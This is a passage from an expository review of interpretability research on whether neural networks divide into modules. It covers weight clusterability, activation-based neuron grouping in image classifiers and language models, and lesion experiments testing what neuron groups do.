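The clearest support came from networks trained to compute 512 different polynomials of two input numbers, x and y, at once. The polynomials are sums of the same few products, such as x²y, so a network could compute each product once and reuse it. After pruning, the networks' average n-cut was 8.01, against 9.30 for their copies, a much larger gap than on MNIST without regularization. The result also held with L1 regularization, where the pruned networks averaged 6.67, against 8.47 for their copies.

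Two other experiments count against the idea. In one, the researchers mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If a network set aside one part for digits and another for lines, it should be more clusterable than a network trained on either set alone. Without dropout, the pruned networks averaged 8.88 on digits and 7.36 on lines. The averages on the mixtures fell between these, at 7.96 or 8.26 depending on whether digits and lines shared ten labels. The researchers warn that the line images are artificial, so the result may not generalize.

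In the other experiment, the networks had to memorize arbitrary labels for 3,000 images of random noise. This task has no obvious sub-tasks, but all ten networks trained without dropout memorized the labels and were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies, with an average n-cut of 8.75 against 9.15 for the copies. The networks that failed to learn their random labels showed no such gap, even after a thousand passes through the data. Clusterability therefore seems to come with learning, whether or not the task divides into natural parts. This makes clusters in the weights weaker evidence that different parts of a network do separate jobs.

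### Clusterable and enmeshed at the same time

Golechha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and searched a weight matrix for groups of neurons, using the clusterability fraction C. With two groups, C was about 0.6, where chance is 0.5, and it fell as the number of groups increased. They also tried grouping neurons by the similarity of their weights' gradients during training, instead of by the weights themselves. This helped a little, but they still described the groups as "highly enmeshed".

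The results for Pythia-70m were similar. With two groups, C was 0.60. With five groups it was 0.21, just above the chance level of 0.20, and with four, six or eight groups it was slightly below chance.

The two findings are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. Filan and colleagues mainly asked whether trained weights are more separable than the same weights shuffled at random, while Golechha and colleagues asked how much of the weight lies between groups, which determines whether someone could study one group and ignore the rest.

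Dividing the n-cuts reported by Filan and colleagues by the number of groups, twelve, gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads out of the group. In an untrained MLP, this share is about 86 per cent. The pruned MNIST networks with dropout are clearly more modular than their shuffled copies, with a share of about 70 per cent against 77 per cent for the copies. Training has organized the weights, but most of each group's connection weight still runs to other groups.

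Each study also leaves out something the other includes. Golechha and colleagues compared C with 1/k, the expected score of an arbitrary grouping. But a clustering algorithm looks for the best grouping, so it can score above 1/k even on random weights. In the six arrangements of the four-neuron network's weights from the previous section, if we split each layer evenly and choose the better pairing, C is 0.99 in two arrangements and 0.50 in the other four. The average is 0.66, above the chance level of 0.5. Without a comparison with shuffled weights, a C of 0.6 could reflect some structure from training or none.

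Filan and colleagues' graphs have a different weakness. They span the whole network, so a low n-cut may reflect depth rather than any division of labour. With two groups, their pruned MLPs had n-cuts of 0.31 to 0.33, so on average only about 16 per cent of a group's connection weight led out of it. The shuffled copies scored almost exactly the same.

A cut between the first and second hidden layers would explain both numbers. The images have 784 pixels, so about half of the network's connections lie between the input and the first hidden layer. If the weight is spread evenly over the connections, separating the input and first hidden layer from the later layers gives an n-cut of about 0.34. Shuffling the weights within each layer doesn't change this value. The two-group score would then be a poor measure of modularity in the usual sense. This may be why no network scored better than its shuffled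 copies with two groups, even though most did with four or more.

### Language models

Most current language models are transformers, and the graph that Filan and colleagues used doesn't fit them well. In an MLP, each neuron passes its output only to the next layer. In a transformer, parts such as neurons and attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, all read from and add to a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Any part can therefore influence any later part, so connections between neighbouring layers show only a small piece of the network.

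Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, replaced the weight between two neurons with a coupling coefficient, which measures how much the directions one part writes to overlap with those a later part reads from. For two neurons, it is the absolute cosine between the writing direction of one and the reading direction of the other. The coefficient lies between 0 and 1, and its chance level comes from rotating one part's directions at random, which plays a similar role to shuffling. Wang computed it for every eligible pair of parts in seven language models, from GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters) to Pythia-6.9B (6.9 billion).

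In each model, between 70 and 89 per cent of pairs of heads were more than two standard deviations from chance. In models with random initial weights, only 2 to 3 per cent were that far above chance, and a similar share were that far below. Heads in a pair above chance are well placed to communicate, while those in a pair below chance are better separated than random weights would make them, because the later head reads mostly from directions that the earlier one doesn't use. Wang followed two Pythia models through training and found that the strong couplings appeared within the first thousand steps. The unusually weak ones appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and kept becoming more common until the end of training.

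This is evidence that training organizes the weights of language models, but a departure from chance doesn't show that a model divides into parts. To look for parts, Wang built a graph of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, keeping only couplings that were unusually strong compared with other pairs of the same kind at the same distance. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. A standard algorithm for finding densely connected groups divided the graph into five communities, and the partition was stable across ten random starting points. Each community spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers.

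Keeping fewer than 4 per cent of the connections tends to make a graph easier to divide, as pruning does, so finding these communities doesn't show that the heads are separate when all their connections are counted. One community did matter for copying repeated text. When Wang froze the outputs of its 30 heads, the model lost 94.7 per cent of this ability, against a median of 1.9 per cent for matched random sets of heads. Wang did not test what the other four communities do. The copying result held in six models up to Pythia-2.8B, but in the larger ones the community could include more than half of the heads in a layer, which makes it less like a small, separate part.

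The results for neurons are different. GPT-2 small has about 620 million pairs of neurons that could communicate, and most are coupled about as strongly as chance predicts. Wang found 140,927 pairs with a coupling of at least 0.2, where chance predicts 14, but these are only about one pair in 4,400. The communities contain only heads, so they don't show whether the neurons of a language model fall into groups.

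There is therefore little evidence about large models. The n-cut comparisons with shuffled weights cover image classifiers and small MLPs trained on polynomials, but no language models, and Filan and colleagues leave open how clusterable networks are in other domains. Golechha and colleagues measured C in an ordinary language model, Pythia-70m, but it is very small. Wang knows of only one earlier attempt at a map of this kind, which ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and left out the neurons. Wang's measurements stop at 6.9 billion parameters, far below the size of the largest language models. They also describe which parts could communicate, but not which parts do so on any particular text.

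## Grouping neurons by how they behave

A weight shows how strongly one neuron could influence another, but not how much it does so on real inputs. Another family of methods therefore groups neurons by behaviour. Researchers run the network on data, measure how similarly each pair of neurons behaves, and group the most similar ones.

### From recordings to groups

Lange and colleagues built a pipeline that treats each hidden layer separately:

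1. Run the trained network on a set of inputs and record every neuron's activation on each one.
2. Compute a similarity score, never below zero, for every pair of neurons in the layer.
3. Build a graph with the neurons as nodes and the similarities as edge strengths, ignoring each neuron's similarity to itself.
4. Search for the partition with the highest Q.

In this graph, unlike the weight graph, neurons in the same layer have edges between them. A strong edge means two neurons behave alike, whether or not any signal passes from one to the other.

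The search first splits the layer in two using an eigenvector, then tries to split the resulting groups, keeping only splits that raise Q. Next it tries moving randomly chosen neurons to other groups, sometimes accepting a slightly lower Q to escape a poor partition. The search also sets the number of groups, which was rarely more than six in layers of 64 neurons.

Network scientists designed Q's chance level for randomly connected graphs, and Lange and colleagues doubt that it suits similarities between neurons. They treat Q as a rough proxy for modular design.

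### Upstream and downstream similarity

The groups depend on how similarity between neurons is defined. Lange and colleagues distinguish upstream similarity, which compares what drives the neurons, from downstream similarity, which compares how they affect the output.

A simple upstream measure is the absolute covariance of two neurons' activations:

- S(i, j) = |Σ (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)| / (N − 1)

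Here hᵢ is the activation of neuron i on one input, h̄ᵢ is its average over all N inputs, and the sum is over those inputs. The score is high when the two neurons' activations rise and fall together, or when one reliably rises as the other falls.

A downstream measure compares the effects of small changes to each neuron:

- S(i, j) = |Σ Σₒ (∂yₒ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₒ/∂hⱼ)| / N

The derivative ∂yₒ/∂hᵢ is the rate at which output o changes as neuron i changes. The inner sum is over the outputs and the outer sum is over the inputs. The score is high when small changes to either neuron shift the same outputs.

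A small network shows how the two measures can disagree. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are the brightness of the left and right halves of an image. Middle neurons h₁ and h₂ copy x₁, while h₃ and h₄ copy x₂. The network outputs the sum of the inputs, y₁ = h₁ + h₃, and their difference, y₂ = h₂ − h₄.

If x₁ and x₂ vary independently with a variance of 1, the upstream similarity is 1 within the pairs {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄} and 0 for every other pair. The best partition is therefore those two pairs, one for each half of the image. The downstream similarity is 1 within {h₁, h₃} and {h₂, h₄} and 0 for every other pair, so the best partition is those two pairs, one for each output. Each partition has a Q of 0.5 on its own similarities and −0.5 on the other measure's similarities, the highest and lowest values possible with two groups.

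The weights don't determine a single best grouping. All eight have the same magnitude, and they connect the inputs, middle neurons and outputs in a ring. The lowest n-cut for two groups is 0.5, and some of the partitions that reach it put h₁ with h₂, while others put h₁ with h₃.

Lange and colleagues also used a second upstream measure, based on whether two neurons are sensitive to the same changes in the input. They added a second downstream measure, based on how much the effect of changing one neuron on the network's error depends on the value of the other. They computed all four with and without rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1, which gave eight measures.

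### Dropout and near-copies

Lange and colleagues applied the eight measures to more than 300 MLPs they had trained on the MNIST digits. Most had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, some had two layers of 256, and some had five layers of 64. They varied the strength of dropout, L1 regularization and L2 regularization, and discarded networks that classified fewer than 80 per cent of the test images correctly. For comparison, they analysed 100 untrained networks of each design.

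Lange and colleagues had expected dropout to lower Q. In the networks with two layers of 64, it raised Q more than either penalty on the weights did, especially on the upstream measures. The number of groups barely changed, so the higher scores came from a sharper contrast between groups. They conclude that dropout makes the neurons within a group behave like near-copies of one another. They suggest that this may protect the network, since a copy can supply the missing information when dropout removes a neuron.

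The effect was much weaker in the networks with 256 neurons per layer. In the five-layer networks, dropout raised the upstream scores most in the early layers and the downstream scores most in the later ones.

This may explain why Filan and colleagues found that dropout made weights more clusterable. It also weakens the case for taking a high score as evidence of a division of labour. Ten copies of one neuron form a perfect group by upstream similarity, but they compute nothing the original doesn't, and removing one of them may have little effect. Lange and colleagues say that the rise in Q has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "module".

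Untrained networks also divided into about two to six groups, and training had little effect on that number. Lange and colleagues suspect that the number reflects the MNIST images more than anything the networks learned.

### How little the two groupings agreed

Lange and colleagues then compared the partitions the eight measures gave for the same layer of the same network. They used a score that is near 0 when two partitions are unrelated and near 1 when one largely predicts the other. Upstream measures usually produced similar groups to one another, as did downstream measures, but upstream and downstream groups had little in common. The same divide appeared in the wider and the deeper networks.

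Two quite different partitions can have almost the same Q, so the disagreement might have come from the search rather than the similarities. To check, the researchers scored the best partition for one measure on the similarities from another, as in the small network above. The results broadly confirmed the divide.

Training made upstream and downstream groups slightly more alike, but they still differed widely. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, whereas upstream measures agreed with one another only after training. With weak regularization, even the upstream measures agreed little.

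The disagreement matters for any claim to have found "the" modules of a network. Two researchers could each find a clean partition of the same layer, group every neuron with different partners, and both be right about the property they measured. In the small network, the choice of grouping also affects what a lesion would reveal. Disabling h₁ and h₃ destroys the sum but leaves the difference intact, as a downstream grouping would suggest. Disabling h₁ and h₂ removes the left half of the image from both calculations, so both outputs are wrong. Someone who tested only whether the network could still produce each output would conclude that the upstream groups weren't modules, although they separate the two sources of information perfectly.

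These networks are small, and it isn't clear that classifying single digits has a modular solution. Lange and colleagues think the two kinds of similarity could plausibly agree more in larger models with more structured tasks. The downstream measures also don't replace lesions, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, and setting a neuron to zero can be a large change.

### Dividing up language models

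Researchers have since looked for similar groups in language models. One study grouped neurons by what activates them, and another grouped weight matrices by how much they affect the output.

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, into groups. They used 8,400 text samples, 1,200 from each of seven categories (coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing), and set aside 1,400 for testing. For every neuron, they averaged the size of its activation over each sample, then rescaled these averages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all samples.

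Their method partitions the neurons and the samples together, pairing each group of neurons with a group of samples. It aims for the neurons in each pair to be unusually active on that pair's samples. To do this, it maximizes the product of a density and a balance score. The density is the average rescaled activation over all the matched neurons and samples, and the balance score is low if any pair of groups is very small. Starting from an ordinary clustering, the algorithm moves each neuron in turn to the group that gives the highest product, then does the same for each sample, and repeats until nothing moves.

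With ten groups in the largest model, the density was 0.70. K-means, the best of five standard clustering methods on this measure, reached 0.64. Chance can't explain densities this high, since by a rough calculation ten equal groups found in pure noise would have a density below 0.1. Neurons in these models clearly become active together on recognizable kinds of text.

Yu and colleagues also described each sample by the average activity of each group of neurons, and trained a simple logistic regression classifier to predict the sample's category from those averages alone. With 15 groups in the largest model, it labelled 82 per cent of the test samples correctly, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Groups from k-means gave 79 per cent, so most of this accuracy doesn't depend on the new method.

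Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, worked with much larger parts. Their "modules" are whole weight matrices, seven in each layer, and each matrix contains millions of weights. They examined Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, three related models with about 7 billion parameters each, and connected these matrices to human cognitive skills as follows:

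1. They listed 53 skills from the literature of cognitive science, such as working memory, planning and empathy, in four broad categories.
2. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets, and asked which skills each question required.
3. For each dataset, they pruned the weights that mattered least to the model's error on it. They scored a matrix by the share of its weights that survived, and lowered all the scores for a dataset if pruning changed the model's accuracy on it.
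4. They linked a skill to a matrix if datasets that required the skill also depended on the matrix.
5. They linked two matrices if they served similar skills, and two skills if they relied on similar matrices.

They then searched both networks for communities with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method. The communities of matrices had distinct mixtures of skills, with p-values below 0.05 for all three models. But the communities of skills did not match the four categories from cognitive science. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 in every model, no matter how much they pruned.

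The matrices weren't well separated either. Bhandari and colleagues calculated each matrix's participation coefficient, which is 0 if all the matrix's links stay within a single community. A matrix with links to only two communities can score at most 0.5. Most matrices scored between 0.6 and 1, so their links must have reached at least three communities.

### Who chose the number of groups

An algorithm chose the number of groups in the studies by Lange and colleagues and Bhandari and colleagues, but that number isn't necessarily a property of the network. The Louvain algorithm can divide the same graph differently from one run to the next, so Bhandari and colleagues ran it 100 times and combined the results by grouping matrices that it often put in the same community.

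Yu and colleagues chose the number of groups themselves, and repeated their analysis with 5, 10, 15 and 20. Neither part of their objective can be used to determine the right number. Doubling the number of groups halves both the neurons and the samples in an average group, which divides the balance score by about four. In the largest model, the balance score fell from 145 million to 36 million to 9 million as the number of groups went from 5 to 10 to 20. Over the same range, the density rose from 0.45 to 1.01, as expected, since smaller groups can fit the data more closely. The product of the balance score and the density was always highest with five groups, the fewest they tried.

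Accuracy on the test samples might be a better guide to the number of groups. In the largest model, accuracy stopped improving beyond 15 groups, but this criterion depends on the seven categories the researchers chose for the samples.

Their balance score also pushes the groups towards equal size, although a model may well devote more neurons to programming than to translation. Yu and colleagues contrast their "decoupled" modules with earlier work that found heavily overlapping sets of neurons, but their method puts every neuron in exactly one group, so the groups couldn't have overlapped. They adopted this rule to simplify the problem, and suggest that further analysis could find the other modules each neuron takes part in.

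### Checking the labels

To name their groups, Yu and colleagues found the samples that activated each one most strongly and asked a language model what those samples had in common. With ten groups in the 3-billion-parameter model, the labels included "Algorithmic Programming" and "Writing". With 20 groups, the writing group was replaced by separate groups for creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions, and report that every group they found had an interpretable function.

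They didn't try the labeling on random groups of neurons. Any group of neurons has some samples that activate it most, and they told the language model that the samples formed categories and asked what the samples had in common. A model given that prompt will usually produce a label even if the samples have little in common. To show that the labels mean more than this, one could mix in random groups of the same sizes and see whether their labels were vaguer. One could also check whether each label predicts which new samples will activate its group.

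The classifier needs the same control, a comparison with random groups. Random groups would also give one number per group for every sample, and a classifier can exploit small, consistent differences even if those numbers are very similar. The comparison with standard clustering methods shows that the new algorithm does somewhat better than they do, but not how well an arbitrary partition would do.

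In an example with five groups, the language model described one group by its short, direct queries and another by its non-English text. These labels describe the form of the input rather than a skill. Upstream similarity would produce such groups even if the neurons did nothing distinctive with the text.

Bhandari and colleagues had a different problem, because their labels describe the questions rather than the model. If GPT-3.5 tends to assign "reasoning" and "working memory" to the same questions, both skills will be linked to the same matrices, even if the model being studied handles them separately. The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance agreement between groupings, but not for mistakes in the labels. The lack of a match with human categories may therefore be due to the labels, the size of the matrices or the way the models work.

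### Confirming the groups by intervention

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether their communities mattered in practice by fine-tuning the models, or continuing their training on narrower data. They chose datasets that matched a community's skills and trained only the matrices in that community. For comparison, they trained an equal number of randomly chosen matrices, all the matrices, or none.

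Training the matching community changed the weights most, but did not clearly improve accuracy over training random matrices. Training everything gave the highest accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that these models spread their skills widely and compare them to the brains of birds and small mammals, in which specialized regions depend heavily on one another.

The fine-tuning experiment is weaker evidence than a lesion because it shows where a model can learn, which may differ from where it already performs a task. Training all the matrices also has the advantage of adjusting more weights. The random set closely matched the community, since it replaced each matrix with one of the same type from a layer or two away. If neighbouring layers do similar work, the comparison could miss specialization that extends over several layers. The validation sets had only 100 samples, too few to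 reliably detect a difference of a few percentage points.

Yu and colleagues didn't disable any of their groups, so their evidence is only correlational. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by disabling them, and in one detailed example compared a group with randomly chosen neurons.

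## Disabling groups of neurons to test what they do

A group of neurons can be easy to separate from the rest of the weight graph, or activate together on one kind of text, without doing anything the network needs. Lesioning tests whether the network needs the group by silencing it and measuring how much worse the network performs. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) argues for this method by comparing it to neurology, where injuries reveal which brain regions are necessary for a task.

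Removing any 50 neurons from a layer of 256 will probably do some harm, removing 100 will probably do more, and some layers tolerate damage better than others. The damage from disabling a chosen group therefore means little on its own, so researchers also disable random groups of the same size in the same layer and check whether disabling the chosen group does more damage.

### Lesioning clusters in image classifiers

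*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* describes a procedure for running this test on every group in a network:

1. Turn the network into a graph, in one of two ways. The edges can come from the weights, as in the n-cut experiments, or from how similarly two neurons respond to images. For the second version, the researchers rank the images by how strongly each one activates a neuron, compare the two neurons' rankings, and square the resulting correlation.
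2. Divide the graph by spectral clustering, either for the whole network at once or for one layer at a time together with its neighbours. The researchers used 16 clusters for small networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet.
3. Split each cluster by layer.
4. For each resulting group, draw 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.
5. Measure the importance and the coherence of all 20 groups.

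Importance is the accuracy the network loses on test images when the researchers set every weight into and out of the group to zero. Because of the third step, when a cluster spans several layers, they only disable the part in one layer at a time.

Coherence is the degree to which the neurons in a group work on the same thing. The researchers measured it in two main ways. The first uses the same lesion but calculates the lost accuracy separately for each class of image, then subtracts the smallest loss from the largest. If a group only recognizes dogs, removing it should reduce accuracy on dogs but not on other classes, which gives a large range. The second, which needs no lesion, adjusts the pixels of an image step by step until it excites the group as strongly as possible, then records the total activation. A single image can strongly excite the whole group only if the group's neurons respond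 to related things.

### Rank and size of the damage

Each group now has a result and 19 controls to compare it with. The researchers combined the comparisons for a network in two ways.

The Fisher statistic uses only each group's rank among its 19 controls. A group that does more damage than all of them gets a percentile of 0.025, a group that does less than all of them gets 0.975, and the 18 ranks in between get evenly spaced values. The statistic is the average of −log p over all the groups, where p is the percentile. The value of −log p ranges from 0.03 for a group in last place to 3.69 for a group in first place. If the clusters were no better than random groups, the average would be about 0.98.

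The effect measure uses the size of the damage. For each group it is 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from disabling the group and μ is the average damage from disabling its controls. The researchers average this over the groups. A value of 1 means that disabling a group does as much damage as disabling its controls, and 1.05 means that it does about 10 per cent more.

The Fisher statistic and the effect measure can disagree. Suppose a network has ten groups and, for each group, disabling one of its controls lowers accuracy by one percentage point on average. Disabling any of three groups lowers accuracy by three points, more than any of that group's controls, and disabling any of the other seven lowers it by half a point, less than any of that group's controls. The Fisher statistic is 1.12, above chance, because it gives heavy weight to groups that lower accuracy more than all their controls.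 The effect measure is 0.92, below chance, because seven of the ten groups matter less than a random group would.

The researchers treat this pattern as a positive result because the clustering found some unusually important groups. That is reasonable if the goal is to find a few groups worth studying, but the pattern is much weaker evidence that the whole network divides into specialized parts.

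These are the results for clusters that the researchers found from the weights of the whole network:

| Network and images | Importance, Fisher (chance 0.98) | Importance, effect (equal 1) | Class range, Fisher | Synthetic image, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.123 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.837 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.682 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
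| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.205 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.926 | 1.13 | not reported |

The evidence that clusters are important is strongest for VGG-16. Its effect measure of 1.205 means that removing a cluster does about one and a half times as much damage as removing an average control group. But the class-range statistic is only 0.49, so removing a cluster harmed the classes more evenly than removing random neurons did. This may be because the clusters detect features that many classes share, such as textures or outlines. The synthetic images are consistent with this explanation, since they excited the clusters more than they excited random groups, although only by about 9 per cent on average.

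In ResNet18, the typical cluster matters no more than a random group of neurons. The effect measure was between 0.93 and 0.98 for all four ways of clustering the network, although the Fisher statistic was always above 1.2. The two kinds of measure disagree most in the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. Its class-range statistic of 2.12 looks like strong evidence of specialization by class, but the corresponding effect measure is 0.41. Disabling a few of the clusters harmed some classes far more than others, but disabling the typical cluster affected the classes much more evenly than disabling random neurons did.

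Clusters built from activations did no better overall than clusters built from weights. This surprised the researchers, because the weights contain no information about what the network does on actual images.

Near-copies of neurons could explain some of these results. Lange and colleagues found that dropout makes neurons duplicate one another, and a group of duplicates would respond to the same image and might matter a good deal without performing any interesting sub-task. To check this, the researchers trained the CIFAR-10 networks again without dropout or L2 regularization, which should leave fewer duplicates. For the clusters in the table, the Fisher statistic for importance fell from 1.50 to 1.27, while the effect measure rose from 0.68 to 1.03. Duplication therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, but the groups that remained did only slightly more damage than random ones.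 The researchers' figures for synthetic images in these networks exactly match the lesion results, probably because of a copying error.

The researchers could see what the clusters did in one case, a small network that added two digits shown side by side. Nearly all the clusters in its first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, which was much less true of random groups. For the larger networks, the procedure doesn't show what any group does. The researchers recommend using it to choose which groups to study more closely.

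### Language-selective units

Because a language model can do many things, researchers can test whether disabling a group of neurons destroys one ability and spares another. An image classifier has one task, so disabling neurons can only change how well it does that task, overall or on particular classes.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the localizer, a method neuroscientists use to find the language regions of a person's brain. Neuroscientists scan the person reading sentences and reading lists of invented words, then select the regions that respond more to the sentences. The researchers gave language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the output of every transformer block (a layer containing attention heads and an MLP). Each unit is therefore one coordinate of the residual stream at a particular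 depth, so Llama-3-8B, which has 32 blocks with 4,096 coordinates each, has 131,072 units. The researchers ranked these units by a t-test, which compares the difference between a unit's average responses to sentences and to non-words with how much those responses vary.

They then silenced the most language-selective units in ten models, from the top 0.125 per cent to the top 1 per cent. For comparison, they silenced three random sets of the same size. Silencing 0.125 per cent of the units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With 1 per cent silenced, Mistral-7B could no longer complete "The quick brown fox" and repeated the word "fool" instead, but it finished the sentence correctly when random units were silenced.

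The same approach was less successful for other abilities. The researchers compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find units for demanding reasoning, and stories about someone's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map to find units for reasoning about other people's minds. Only three of ten models did worse on difficult mathematics when the researchers removed the selected units than when they removed random ones, and only four did worse on questions about beliefs.

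These lesions don't show a double dissociation. People with damage to the brain's language regions can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others think. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their lesioned models can't, because a language model receives every task as text and must understand that text to answer.

The random controls were also less closely matched than those in the image classifiers, because they came from the rest of the model rather than from the same layers. If the language-selective units were concentrated in layers where any damage badly hurts performance, that would explain part of the difference.

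### Silencing can break more than the part's job

A more serious objection is that setting a neuron to zero can destroy a signal even when that neuron's activation contains no information about the input. For example, a neuron might have an activation h of 10 on every input, while the next neuron computes ReLU(x + h − 10), where x is a signal that varies between 0 and 9. The second neuron outputs x. Setting h to zero changes its output to ReLU(x − 10), which is zero for every input. Setting h to its average of 10 would have changed nothing.

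Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that zeroing activations undermines the evidence for language-selective units. Activations are seldom exactly zero, so zeroing them can put a network into states that never occur in normal use, and the damage may have little to do with the units' role. The localizer could make this worse. Some coordinates in language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and the localizer is likely to select them because it looks for large differences in activation. Even storing these values with less precision badly damages a model, so zeroing them might too, whatever they do.

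The random sets can't show whether zeroing the selected units did so much harm because they were selective for language or because some were outliers. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew these sets from the units the localizer hadn't selected, so if the localizer had picked all the outliers, no control would contain one. They also found that the selected units responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, which supports the claim that the units are selective but doesn't explain the harm. Better controls would include outlier units that aren't selective for language.

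Some ways of disabling neurons disrupt a network less than setting their activations to zero. Researchers can replace each neuron's activation with its average over many inputs, though this can also create unusual states. For example, a neuron that is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the rest has an average of 5, a value it never takes. Researchers can instead use the neuron's activation on a different input, so that each replacement is a value the neuron really produces.

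### Lesions that spare other tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used activations from other inputs in a much larger experiment. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each pair, they estimated how much every MLP neuron contributed to the answer by multiplying the difference in the neuron's activation between the two problems by the rate at which changing that activation affects the model's preference for the right answer.

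They then took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for one task, gave them the activations they would have had on the alternative problem, and measured the model's accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks. These are the average losses over the six models:

| Neurons disabled | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
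| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Across the four domains, disabling one domain's neurons caused an average loss of 25.9 per cent in that domain and 2.5 per cent in the others, which is close to a double dissociation. Lesions to language neurons caused grammatical errors but left most of the model's reasoning intact. Lesions to physical reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. The pattern held in each of the six models, and Han and colleagues got similar results whether they set the neurons to zero or to their average values.

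As a control, the researchers analysed GPT-2, an older model that can't do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning weren't separate from one another. The separation among kinds of reasoning in the larger models therefore doesn't come merely from how the researchers built the problems, or from the vocabulary that tasks in a domain share.

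This method of choosing neurons may still make the models look more divided than they are. A neuron gets a high score only if it behaves differently on the two versions of a problem. Much of the processing, such as recognizing the words, is the same for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so the neurons that do it will score low even if every domain depends on them. The experiment finds the neurons that distinguish one answer from another within a domain, and these are largely separate across domains, but it doesn't measure how much of the model the domains share. The average within each domain also includes closely related tasks, such as arithmetic problems in different formats, which one would expect to share neurons.

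Hanna and colleagues found less separation with a method that tests whether parts of a model are sufficient for a task as well as necessary. For each of ten tasks, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between a model's parts that can do the task almost alone. A circuit had to keep at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when they replaced everything outside it with activations from an altered input. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, and five tested its use, such as recalling a country's capital. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, two circuits for form typically shared 15 per cent of their combined connections. A circuit for form and a circuit for use typically shared 11 per cent, so by this measure there is no single language network.

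When the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task, however, circuits from tasks about form did better on other tasks about form than on tasks about use. A circuit can apparently perform another circuit's task without sharing many of its connections.

Hanna and colleagues counted connections between whole attention heads and whole MLP layers, so the circuits for two tasks that use different neurons in the same MLP layer could still appear to share that layer's connections. Han and colleagues compared individual neurons and studied much larger models. Either difference could explain why domains look more distinct in Han and colleagues' results.

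### Neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B

All these experiments began with abilities that people had already named. If a model divides its work in some other way, a search for "social reasoning neurons" could miss the real boundaries. Shilov and colleagues therefore searched for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly uses together, and only afterwards tried to establish what the groups do. Their method has four steps:

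1. Take about ten million passages of text, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each one, score every MLP neuron at the position where the model predicts the next word or part of a word. The score is the size of the neuron's activation multiplied by how sensitive the model's top prediction is to it. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. Connect two neurons if they appear together among the top neurons much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
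3. Run a community detection algorithm on the resulting graph at six settings, from coarse to fine, and keep the groups of up to 128 neurons. Set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which are among the top neurons on more than a fifth of the passages.
4. Test the groups on another ten million passages.

To check the scores, the researchers looked for neurons that an earlier study had linked to arithmetic. For four kinds of arithmetic question, the 40 top-scoring neurons in the relevant layer included 61 to 93 per cent of those previously identified.

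The tests use the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities shift. It is zero if they stay the same. A group passes on a passage if it meets three conditions in at least one set of the layers that it spans:

- **Necessity:** setting the group's neurons in those layers to zero shifts the prediction by at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero, apart from the always-on ones, shifts it by at most 0.2.
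- **Layer necessity:** setting all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero, again apart from the always-on ones, shifts it by at least 0.7. Without this condition, any group could pass the sufficiency test in layers that don't affect the prediction.

One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". In a test on 8,000 passages ending in "an", silencing the six neurons shifted the prediction by a median of 4.99, while silencing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Silencing all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four that are always on shifted it by a median of only 0.053. Other groups complete fixed phrases, close brackets, copy a name from earlier in the text, or add numbers.

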